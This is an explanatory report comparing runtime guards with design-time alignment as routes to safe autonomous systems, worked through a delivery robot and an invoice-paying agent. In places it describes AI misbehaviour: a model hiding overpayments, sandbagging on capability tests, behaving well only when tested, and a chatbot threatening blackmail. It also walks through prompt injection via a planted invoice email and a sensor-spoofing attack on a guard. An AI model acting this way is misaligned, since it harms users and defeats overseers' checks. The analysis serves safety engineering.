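# Runtime robustness and design-time alignment as routes to safe autonomous systems

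## Autonomous systems, hostile conditions and the two approaches to safety

Runtime robustness and design-time alignment are two approaches to making autonomous systems safe. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include self-driving cars and software agents, which are programs in which an AI model operates other software to send messages, edit files or buy things.

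All autonomous systems meet hostile operating conditions, meaning conditions that make a system fail, whether by accident (a fault, bad weather, an unfamiliar input) or because an attacker arranged them. Runtime robustness is the ability of the whole deployed system to stay within safe limits under those conditions. Design-time alignment is work before deployment to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The design-time approach also includes interpretability, which is the study of a model's internal activity to learn what it computes and why, and formal proof, which uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property. Developers use all three to establish grounds for trusting a system before anyone puts it to work. Many developers do both runtime and design-time work, but there is a dispute over which of the two a safe system should mainly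 rely on.

### A delivery robot and a payments agent

This report uses two examples throughout. One is a delivery robot, a small wheeled machine that carries food along the pavement. About 100 of them, belonging to Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, worked in Chicago in the spring of 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). The robots' AI software uses cameras and other sensors to respond to the street in real time, and remote human operators watch and can help steer.

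These robots can hurt people without touching them. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. The city's transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported for the Estonian public broadcaster that the robot left before the police arrived. Starship disputes that it fled. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, the company said its telemetry showed the robot waiting at a safe spot beside the road for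 several minutes. Starship said the robot misread the signal because of night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up.

The other example is a software agent that reads a small firm's email and pays its bills. When an invoice arrives, the agent's software passes the text of the email and the firm's standing instructions to a language model. The model outputs a payee, an account and a sum, which the software sends to the bank as a payment order. Nobody at the firm checks each order. An attacker who knows this can send an email containing instructions, for instance that the supplier's account has changed and that the balance is due today. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent reads to try to make the agent serve the attacker.

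A coalition of global banks has warned that AI agents that buy on a consumer's behalf could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) places autonomous systems on a scale according to how much of the work AI does. At one end, AI handles only perception and conventional engineering does the rest. At the other, AI does nearly everything. The two examples are far apart on this scale. A delivery robot has brakes, motors and a known top speed, all of which engineers understand well, while a payments agent may be little more than a general-purpose language model with instructions and access to a bank account.

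### The model and the system around it

An AI model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers are set by training on data. It takes an input, such as a camera image or an email, and returns an output, but it cannot carry out that output by itself. The system is the model plus everything that connects it to the world: the sensors or data feeds that supply its input, the motors or payment software that carry out its output, the permissions that limit what it can reach, and the people who supervise it. Some systems also have a guard, a component outside the model that checks the model's actions or the system's state and can block or override the model.

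Two robot crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show why the distinction is useful, because neither company's explanation involved an AI model's goals. On 22 March a Serve robot went through the glass of a bus shelter. The company's chief executive told reporters that three internal sensors, which normally back one another up, had all failed at the same moment. Two days later a Coco robot hit another shelter. Coco attributed that crash to muted light, which made the glass hard to detect, and to a remote operator who chose to steer round a post by going through the shelter. Serve's robots now slow down near bus shelters, and Coco has given its operators more training and a rule never to cross a shelter.

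The payments agent also has surrounding parts, though they are less visible. The firm can cap the agent's daily spending or restrict it to a list of approved payees. It can also keep records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, described in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), creates records that show, if a transaction is disputed, what information each participant had. These records sit outside the model, but they are not a guard because they do not stop a payment that the user never approved. Spending permissions also have a gap. As Wagman (2026) writes in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A cap of 500 euros limits the loss from a bad purchase, but the model still chooses what to buy.

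### Basic terms

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. No complex technology is free of all risk, so somebody has to judge how much is acceptable. Habli considers this a social judgement that should involve the people who bear the risk.

A hazard is a situation that could cause harm. In Tallinn, the hazard was a robot on the crossing while traffic was moving, and the harm was the passengers' falls. Engineers work on hazards because they can often remove or contain them before they cause harm.

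A specification states exactly what the system must do and must never do. Writing one is harder than it looks. The firm's owner wants the agent to pay what the firm owes and nothing else, but a program cannot simply look up "what the firm owes". Habli calls the gap between human intentions and the concrete specifications that developers work from "under-specificity", and considers it worst for general-purpose models, whose makers often avoid stating a purpose.

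The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. After the Chicago crashes, the roboticist Vijay Kumar explained that winter dirt on a bus shelter makes the glass easier for a robot to detect, and that a rainstorm makes it harder by washing the dirt off. A domain that lists only "rain" may therefore miss how rain affects detection. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Starship's head of operations as saying of the Tallinn collision that "exceptional situations do occur", but a lit advertisement near a junction after dark is hardly exceptional in a city. Either the robot failed inside its domain or the domain was incomplete. Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated, which in effect made the domain smaller.

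| Term | Delivery robot | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot is on a crossing while traffic is moving | The agent is about to pay an account to which the firm owes nothing |
| One line of a specification | Never enter a crossing against a red signal | Never pay a supplier whom the firm has not approved |
| Operational design domain | Mapped pavements, in stated light and weather | One firm's mailbox, stated currencies, sums up to a stated limit |
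| Hostile condition, by accident | An illuminated advertisement near the signal | An invoice with a misprinted account number |
| Hostile condition, by attack | A sticker that makes a road sign unreadable to the model | An email with planted instructions |
| Possible guard | A separate controller that stops the motors near an obstacle | A program that rejects any payee not on a list |

Accidents and attacks can exploit the same weakness. Stickers on a stop sign can fool an image-recognition model whether someone put them there as a prank or as sabotage. Engineers have traditionally handled the two cases separately, and Habli notes that unintended harm counts as a safety accident and malicious harm as a security event. The difference matters for prediction because an adaptive attacker studies a robot's defences and changes the attack in response, whereas the weather does not respond to them.

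Design time is the period before deployment, when developers choose data, train the model, write the surrounding software and test the result. Runtime is when the system is operating in the world. The boundary between them is not sharp, because developers often update models and users adapt them after release. One product may pass from design time to runtime many times a year.

Developers present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A safety case for the delivery robot would name the city and streets, list the hazards and the controls for each, and give the test results and analyses that support each step of the argument. Makers of aviation, medical and defence technology must produce safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains that this requirement puts the burden of proof on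 the developer, who must show that the product stays below the maximum risk set by the regulator.

### Where the two approaches come from

Runtime robustness grew out of safety engineering. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, date the field to around 1950, when engineers had to deal with the risks of space flight and some military technology. At first they concentrated on things that break, such as a structure giving way or a chemical process overheating. Methods for making software dependable followed in the 1980s. With autonomous systems, engineers also had to ask whether a system is safe even when every part works exactly as its designers intended.

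Engineers reason down from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and up from a component to what its failure would do to the whole system. They then design the system so that no single failure leads to a hazard, by duplicating parts, using parts of different kinds, or building the critical ones to a very high standard. Both the analysis and the design depend on where the system is used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot in a care home and in a factory. In the care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In the factory the people most at risk are likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

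Alignment research began from a different worry, that a machine might pursue the goal its makers wrote down instead of the one they meant. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this concern in 1960. Modern work often concerns training, in which developers of many AI models reward some outputs over others. A model can learn to collect the reward in ways nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. For example, a robot whose training rewarded only short delivery times might learn to cross on a red light, even if its sensors and brakes worked perfectly.

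Public interest in the safety of general-purpose models rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and 16 major developers later agreed to publish safety frameworks. McDermid and colleagues call work on the safety of these models "upstream" safety, because it deals with a model before anyone adapts it to a particular job, and they call traditional safety engineering "downstream". Upstream safety covers more than alignment. It includes whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which depends on the model's abilities as well as its aims. The evidence usually comes from evaluations, which are standard tests of a model's abilities and behaviour, and from red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave.

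The two traditions use some of the same words differently. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) introduces the term "alignment safety cases" to distinguish the documents that developers of the most advanced models have begun to write from older safety cases. One of the hazardous events in its worked example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while holding other aims. McDermid and colleagues, by contrast, give the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dose. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between alignment, which concerns whether a system meets somebody's intent, and safety, which concerns the absence of harm, including harm that follows from the intent itself. By these definitions, a payments agent that moves stolen money as a thief intends is aligned but not safe.

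### The two positions and what depends on them

Advocates of the system-first approach would treat the AI model as a component that nobody can fully trust and seek safety in the architecture around it, through outside monitoring, diverse components and a safe fallback state. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the aim as "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI". They want regulators and funders to consider the deployed system and its application.

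Those who put alignment first think developers should settle a model's goals before giving it the power to act, so that no part of the system works against its own safeguards. Training, interpretability and, where possible, proof are meant to give developers reason to believe they have succeeded. Proponents of this view would still use runtime guards to protect against mistakes.

Many people take a position between the two approaches. The *International AI Safety Report* recommends defence in depth, the use of several imperfect protections together, and compares it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease. That advice leaves open how much to invest in each layer, a choice that first becomes practical when setting a budget. A robot company with a fixed budget can hire more remote operators, buy a sensor that detects clean glass by sound, which one of Kumar's students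 is developing, or spend the money on training and studying the model. Governments and charitable funders face the same decision across a whole field of research.

The choice between runtime robustness and design-time alignment determines what regulators inspect and which of them inspect it. Authorities are mostly responsible for one sector. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency would be responsible for AI that plans a ship's voyage, and Chicago's City Council decides whether delivery robots may stay on the city's pavements after the current trial ends in May 2027. Both can examine a system where it is used. But a general-purpose model may serve ships, hospitals and banks at once, and an authority responsible for only one of these is poorly placed to judge the model itself.

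The choice of approach also affects the decision to release a system, because the two traditions measure success on different scales. In downstream work, the target for unsafe failures may be one in a million hours of operation, or stricter. McDermid and colleagues compare this with published evaluations of language models, in which attempts to get round a model's safety training succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that whether such a rate is tolerable depends on the use, which the developers' frameworks barely address. A firm that connects a model to its bank account knows the use, but it usually lacks the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how often the model will fail.

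## What robustness and alignment each cover, and what "main route" can mean

The dispute between runtime robustness and design-time alignment conflates two distinctions. The first is whether the safety work happens before deployment or during operation. The second is whether that work helps the system withstand hostile conditions or gives it the right aims. Each term pairs one timing with one property, but developers also work on robustness before deployment and on alignment during operation.

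### Timing and property

| | Work before deployment | Work during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Withstanding hostile conditions | Training a model on attacks; proving that a controller always stops in time | Stopping the motors near an obstacle; asking a person to approve an unfamiliar invoice |
| Having the right aims | Rewarding intended behaviour in training; studying the model's internal activity | Monitoring a running agent for signs that it is working against its user |

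Runtime robustness is an ability of the system in operation, but developers often do much of the work behind it before deployment. In adversarial training, for example, they produce inputs designed to make a model fail and then train the model to handle them correctly. A formal proof about a robot's braking is also design-time work.

Some tools belong to both design time and runtime. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) fitted simulated cars with shields, which are programs that block or replace actions that could lead to a collision. The shields were computed from mathematical models of the car and a pedestrian, and then acted while the car was driving.

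Checks on a system's aims can also continue after deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plan for two lines of defence against bad aims in very capable models. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue such aims. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring what it does.

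Deciding which property is more important therefore does not settle when to work on it. Someone who thinks bad aims are the greatest danger may distrust all tests before deployment and prefer to spend money on monitoring, while someone who worries mainly about rain and glare may prefer to spend it on training.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Engineers can define robustness as a limit on the worst loss a system suffers under a stated set of disturbances. Let C be the set of conditions that the system has to withstand. For each condition c, let L(c) be the loss to expect when c occurs, and let p(c) be the share of the time that it occurs. Then:

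average loss = Σ p(c) × L(c), summed over every c in C

worst-case loss = the largest L(c) for any c in C

A system is robust over C if its worst-case loss stays below a limit people have judged acceptable. The invented figures below show how far the two measures can diverge. They are the number of times each of two delivery robots enters a crossing on red per 10,000 crossings.

| Condition | Share of crossings | Robot A | Robot B |
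|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 1 | 10 |
| Rain | 9% | 1 | 10 |
| Night, with an illuminated advertisement near the signal | 1% | 500 | 10 |
| Average loss | | 6 | 10 |
| Worst-case loss | | 500 | 10 |

Robot A is better on average but 50 times worse in its worst condition. A company might reasonably choose A if the advertisements are rare and traffic is slow, but it should not if someone might want the robot to fail. An attacker who can put up a lit panel can cause the 1% condition at will, so the shares in the table no longer apply and the worst case becomes the relevant measure.

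Ordinary training usually targets an average. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the standard aim is to maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. π is the model's rule for choosing actions, r is the reward for taking action a in state s at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. E is the average over the ways events could unfold, so a model can score well and still fail badly in a rare condition. Other objectives put more weight on bad outcomes. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), training for the worst-performing group of conditions improves reliability there but lowers average performance somewhat. Another measure, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

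Worst-case loss is a limited guide to safety because engineers choose both C and what L counts. Snow is not in the table, so the worst-case loss doesn't show whether Robot B fails in it. If L counts only red-light crossings, a robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp while it waits for green gets a perfect score.

### Where the definitions overlap

Some definitions of alignment include robustness. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference of AI scientists, gives a common definition of alignment as making an AI's goals, values and behaviour consistent with what its creators or operators intend. Scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, the most advanced systems have, so much research uses a narrower working definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". The Consensus describes robust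 systems as those that continue to behave as intended in a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure.

Under the working definition, robustness is alignment that holds up in bad conditions. A model that gives dangerous instructions in response to a cleverly worded request fails at both robustness and alignment. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists resistance to such requests and to prompt injection among the objectives of alignment.

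Other definitions set the boundary of misalignment differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes misalignment as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. Its example is an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and expose them, which nobody had intended. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and call the harm a mistake if the system did not know. They interpret "knowing" broadly enough to include a bias that the model has learned as a kind of instinct.

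Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, identify three ideals behind the word "alignment". A system should reliably do the task it is given, it should not worsen harmful trends in society, and it should not pursue aims that could end in AI taking control from people. The Starship robot that misread a signal in Tallinn was misaligned by the first ideal, but its error had nothing to do with AI taking control.

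Alignment can be compared with robustness only if it is defined narrowly, as what a system tries to do when it has accurate information and nobody is interfering with it. If it included every kind of good behaviour, it would include robustness too, and asking which to put first would make no sense. Under the narrow definition, a payments agent that would send money to the wrong account even without interference or false information has bad aims, while one that does so only after reading a planted instruction lacks robustness. The distinction is harder to apply in practice, because a developer observes only behaviour, and a model with bad aims might behave well whenever it detects a test.

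### Where the danger comes from

The danger may come from the environment, an attacker, the system's own aims or a wrong specification, and each calls for different evidence. A company can estimate a vehicle's failure rate in rain from many rainy trips, but an adaptive attacker can change tactics, so last month's failure rate may not predict next month's well. The attacker may also be a user who gives the system a harmful task.

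A model with bad aims resembles an attacker who already has access to the system and may know its safeguards. A wrong specification involves no adversary, but it is hard to detect. Engineers usually test a system against its specification, so a system built to a wrong one can pass every test.

Shah and colleagues sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent: the user in misuse, the AI system in misalignment, and no one in mistakes. They also recognise structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems when no single one is at fault. These do not fit neatly under any of the four sources above. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing, to make severe harm much less likely from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. But they are concerned with harm on the scale of humanity,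 while a robot company has to worry about nine injured bus passengers, and mistakes may be most of its problem.

Car makers already use standards that divide hazards by cause. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers faults in a vehicle's electronics in the ISO 26262 series and attacks in ISO/SAE 21434. Its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. An ISO table that matches causes of hazards to standards includes weather, confused drivers and the shortcomings of AI algorithms, but has no row for a system that pursues an aim of its own. This gap matters little for automatic braking but more for a software agent built on a general-purpose model, because the agent's developers cannot assume that every failure will be a fault, a shortcoming or an attack.

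### Four difficult cases

Suppose the payments agent pays every invoice in full on the day it falls due. It never crashes, and no planted instruction affects it. The owner wanted it to withhold payment on disputed invoices but forgot to include this in its instructions, so the agent is losing the firm money even though it is reliable.

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) explains this case by separating reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing toxins into the surrounding area.

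Leveson's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed on Mars. As expected, its legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these signals as proof of landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, so making either more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft. The designers had not considered how the two would interact.

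A system can also be safe without being reliable. A robot that stops whenever its camera data is uncertain will often fail to deliver lunch, but it may be very safe if it stops on the pavement. Engineers call a system fail-safe when its failures leave it in a safe state.

ISO's standard on intended functionality applies the same idea to road vehicles. It defines safety of the intended functionality as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which include gaps in the specification as well as poor performance by sensors or software. The ISO 26262 series, by contrast, assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. The terms of the intended-functionality standard also fit Starship's account of the Tallinn collision. In that account, an illuminated advertisement was part of the triggering condition, the software's reading of the signal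 was the insufficiency, and the collision did not require a broken part.

Alignment would prevent the payments agent's error only if it meant doing what the owner wanted rather than what the owner wrote. But doing what the owner wants is not the same as being safe, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that AI developers who equate the two have avoided responsibility for safety.

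Now suppose the agent tries to pay only genuine debts, but an attacker's email convinces it that a supplier has changed banks. The agent sends the money to the attacker even though its aims are good. Some alignment methods may even make this kind of takeover easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system after building it. Anyone who can correct a system can also repurpose it, so corrigibility protects the owner only if the system can distinguish the owner from an impostor. The argument shows that this tension is possible, but not how often it leads to harm.

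An agent can also be very hard to attack and still have bad aims. If training rewarded the payments agent for balanced accounts, it might learn to disguise overpayments instead of avoiding them. It could then ignore every instruction planted in an invoice and still disguise overpayments consistently, even under heavy load or with messy data. Qi and colleagues consider robustness "often necessary but not sufficient for safety" for this reason. They say such an agent could arise through specification gaming, where a system meets the literal objective but violates its intent, or through goal misgeneralisation, where a system's abilities carry over to new conditions but its intended goal does not.

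Greater competence could make this agent more dangerous. Jha and colleagues distinguish between harm caused by incompetence, such as when a user believes a model's false statement, and harm caused by misdirected competence. Making a model's statements more accurate reduces the first kind of harm, but some researchers fear that it would also help a misaligned model deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues propose this effect as a question for experiments and do not measure it. The concern is therefore a reason to test for the trade-off, not to leave models inaccurate.

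The last case is an agent with bad aims that lacks the means to do harm. If the payments agent can read invoices but cannot send money, it may be safe however bad its aims are, provided that nobody acts on its output without checking it. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case, in which developers use tests to argue that a model lacks the abilities needed to cause a given harm. They propose it for misuse, but the reasoning also applies here. The argument depends on tests that show the model's full abilities, and a model could deliberately underperform. It also no longer holds if the developer installs a stronger model or the firm gives the agent a bank login.

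### What "main route" can mean

People who call one approach the main route to safety may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another.

People who call an approach the "main route" may mean that no system can be acceptably safe without it. One counterexample is enough to refute this claim, and the agent that cannot send money shows that good aims are not necessary in every system. A defender of alignment can make the narrower claim that good aims are necessary in any system capable of getting around its safeguards. Researchers could test that by deliberately giving models bad aims and seeing which safeguards still work. The claim that robustness is necessary is easier to defend, because every deployed system encounters some faults, but developers cannot use it to decide how much robustness a system needs.

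They may mean that the approach is sufficient on its own. A system that had the property and still caused harm would be evidence against this. The agent that disguises overpayments shows that robustness is not sufficient, and the hijacked agent shows the same for good aims. Either claim can still be defended by widening the definitions. If "alignment" includes resisting every attack and serving everyone's real interests, it is nearly sufficient by definition, but a developer learns nothing from that about what to build.

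A budget holder is more likely to mean that the approach reduces risk the most for each unit of effort:

value of a measure = (risk before − risk after) ÷ cost

Suppose the payments agent is expected to lose the firm €10,000 a year. A list of approved payees takes two days to set up and prevents 90% of the loss, or €4,500 per day of work. Further training takes 30 days and on its own prevents 60%, or €200 per day of work. With the list already in place, only €1,000 of expected loss remains. The same training then prevents €600, or €20 per day of work, assuming it works equally well on the losses the list misses. The figures are invented, but they show that the value of a measure depends on which others are already in place.

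Trials could test this claim by adding and removing protections on the same system and recording the losses each time. Such trials are practical for common losses but much less useful for rare catastrophes, because there are too few events to count. Shah and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, because developers have to prepare for severe harm before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause it.

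The fourth claim is about which part of the safety case the conclusion depends on most. A reviewer can test this by removing one claim and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If engineers can show that a delivery robot is too light and slow to seriously injure anyone in a collision, the argument about collisions hardly depends on the robot's aims. The argument about traffic still depends on them, because a bus may brake for even the lightest robot. A fixed list of payees is impractical for an agent that has to deal with new suppliers every day, so its safety case depends more on the model.

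The strength of the evidence for each part matters here, as does whether one cause could defeat several parts at once. Habli values safety cases because they make implicit assumptions explicit and let others question whether the evidence is sufficient. Attacks by friendly testers can provide some of that evidence. Shah and colleagues note that these tests can measure how hard it is to reach a model's dangerous abilities, but that more research is needed to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk.

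A property can be necessary for safety and still be a poor basis for a safety case, because developers may be unable to show that the system has it. The claim that very capable systems must have good aims is therefore compatible with Bloomfield and Rushby's view that safety arguments should rest on the architecture around the model. But the two positions conflict when a system is so capable that its guards may fail and nobody can yet show that its aims are good. The developer then has to find better evidence, give the system less power or not deploy it.

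## How runtime guards keep an untrusted component within safe limits

Engineers can let an untrusted AI model control a machine if a trusted backup can take over in time. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a guard monitors the machine and switches control to the backup before the machine crosses a safety limit.

Runtime assurance appeals to engineers largely because of the evidence regulators demand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers in commercial aviation have to show that an aircraft stays within strict limits despite any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can yet show that for a large neural network. A guard can be a much simpler program because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, not fly it well. Checking the guard gets no harder as the network grows more complex,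 and engineers need not repeat the check when they change the network. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the network itself, while some engineers argue that guards make its alignment a secondary matter.

### The Simplex architecture

One common design, the Simplex architecture, has four parts besides the machine itself.

| Part | Task | In the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Proposes actions, which nobody has to trust | The AI model that steers and sets the speed |
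| Monitor | Compares the machine's state with a safety limit | A program that compares the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance |
| Backup controller | Supplies an action that engineers have verified | Full braking in a straight line |
| Decision logic | Sends one of the two actions to the motors | A switch |

The monitor and the decision logic make up the guard. Many times a second, the system goes through the same steps:

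1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The guard predicts the state that the machine would reach a moment later if it took that action.
3. The guard checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state.
4. If so, the guard passes the action on unchanged. If not, it sends the backup's action instead.

The guarantee comes from repeating the third step. If the backup can keep the robot safe now, the guard accepts a new action only if the backup will still be able to do so afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it can still work, so the robot never reaches a state where the backup is too late. This holds however the controller chooses its actions, as long as every action passes through the guard. The controller could be a neural network, a tired person or a program written to crash the robot.

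Designers also have to decide when the guard should return control to the untrusted controller. Some guards return it as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a set condition, such as a person inspecting the machine. Returning control immediately can make the machine switch repeatedly between the two controllers, which wears out its parts.

The backup is usually simple, but Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which even a neural network can propose escape routes. The guard checks each route before relying on it and keeps the last one that passed. If the network then fails to find another, the machine follows the stored route to safety.

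ASTM International, a standards organisation, has written a standard, F3269, for this kind of architecture in unmanned aircraft. The first version dates from 2017, and a later one allows designs that adjust an action instead of switching to a backup. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the standard's developers want the US aviation regulator to accept the guard as sufficient, so that a company can improve the AI component after certification without having the whole aircraft certified again.

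F3269 allows several backups on one aircraft, each for a different danger, and these can conflict. For example, an aircraft may be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One experimental design deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may climb clear of the ground but cross the airspace boundary. A single guard that accounts for both limits could find a manoeuvre that stays within them, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

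### Safe states and states that only look safe

A guard needs to distinguish the allowed set of states from the safe set. The allowed set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only the allowed states from which the machine can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling towards a wall at 100 miles an hour, two feet away from it. The car is in the allowed set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

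For the delivery robot, let d be the distance to an obstacle, v the speed, τ the delay before the brakes take effect and b the braking deceleration. The robot is in the safe set if:

d ≥ vτ + v² ÷ (2b)

A robot's stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay before braking plus the distance it covers while braking. At 5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2.5 m/s², the robot covers 1 metre during the delay and 5 metres while braking, so the guard must act when the obstacle is 6 metres away. At half that speed, the robot needs only 1.75 metres to stop.

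The safe set depends on the backup as well as on the rules. If wet pavement halves the braking, the safe set shrinks and the guard has to act at 11 metres. The backup must also end in a condition that the system can safely maintain. A robot can stand still, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup may end in a circling pattern that it can repeat safely. Engineers call these end conditions the backup set.

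Only fairly simple machines have a formula like the robot's. For complicated ones, the guard can simulate the backup while the machine is running. It accepts an action if the simulated escape breaks no rule and ends in the backup set. This method works better in changing surroundings, but the longer the escape takes, the more any error in the simulation matters.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex guard lets the robot approach at full speed and then brakes as hard as possible. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function h of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The guard permits only actions that satisfy:

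dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and rises as h rises. The machine may use up its safety reserve, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the reserve shrinks. At the edge of the safe set the reserve may not fall at all, so a machine that starts inside the set stays there. The guard picks the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal.

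If we ignore the delay, the robot's reserve is h = d − v² ÷ (2b), the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The reserve changes at the rate dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), where a is the robot's acceleration. The table uses α(h) = h per second and a speed of 5 m/s.

| Distance to obstacle | Reserve h | What the guard permits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 m | Any acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 5 m | Holding speed, but not accelerating |
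| 7.5 m | 2.5 m | Braking at 1.25 m/s² or harder |
| 5 m | 0 m | Full braking at 2.5 m/s² |

A steeper α would let the robot come closer before the guard intervened, and the intervention would then be more abrupt.

The difficult part is finding a suitable h. If an engineer used only the distance, h = d, then dh/dt would be −v. The brakes cannot change v instantly, so there might be no available action that met the condition. For a machine with many moving parts, engineers often have to settle for an h that covers only part of the true safe set, which restricts the machine more than necessary.

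### Shielding for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, an agent often has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is acceptable in a video game but not near a road. A runtime guard called a shield can block or replace such actions during and after training. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to build shields.

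To build a runtime guard called a shield, engineers start with a safety rule in formal logic and a model of everything in the environment that affects that rule. A program treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the environment could force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. The shield allows every action that keeps the agent out of the marked states.

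For example, the delivery robot might need 6 seconds to clear a crossing where the green signal flashes for 8 seconds before turning red. The shield would block entry once the signal has flashed for more than 2 seconds, because the robot could no longer get across in time. A rule that only forbids entering on red would let the robot start with 3 seconds left and leave it in front of traffic.

Könighofer and colleagues classify shields by whether they act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and a post-shield overrides an unsafe choice. When outcomes depend on chance and no action is perfectly safe, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of staying safe is below a threshold. Researchers who built shields for 43 safety rules in 31 Atari games produced the safest agents for those games at the time.

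These games have rules that a program can model completely. The calculation takes too long for a large environment, and the table of safe actions becomes too big. If the environment is partly unknown, the program has no complete model. One solution is to analyse only the next few steps while the agent is running. This analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits agents that can safely pause until it finishes.

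### When the sensor is wrong

Now let an attacker interfere with the delivery robot's distance sensor so that every reading is 2 metres too long. The robot approaches a person at 5 m/s. The guard acts when the reading falls to 6 metres, exactly as its designers intended, but the person is only 4 metres away. The robot covers 1 metre during the delay and has 3 metres left for braking. Its speed on impact is:

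√(5² − 2 × 2.5 × 3) = √10 ≈ 3.2 m/s

The guard made the right comparison and the brakes worked at full strength, so an engineer who tested either one later would find no fault.

Adding a margin of 2 metres would restore safety, because the guard would then act at a reading of 8 metres, when the true distance is 6 metres. The company could instead keep the 6-metre threshold and limit the robot to 4 m/s, because it needs exactly 4 metres to stop from that speed.

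A margin protects only against distance errors no larger than the margin itself. If the attacker adds 3 metres to the measured distance instead of 2, a robot with the 2-metre margin still hits the person at about 2.2 m/s. An attacker who knows the margin will try to exceed it. The same error can happen without an attacker if the sensor measures through the clean glass of a bus shelter to the wall behind.

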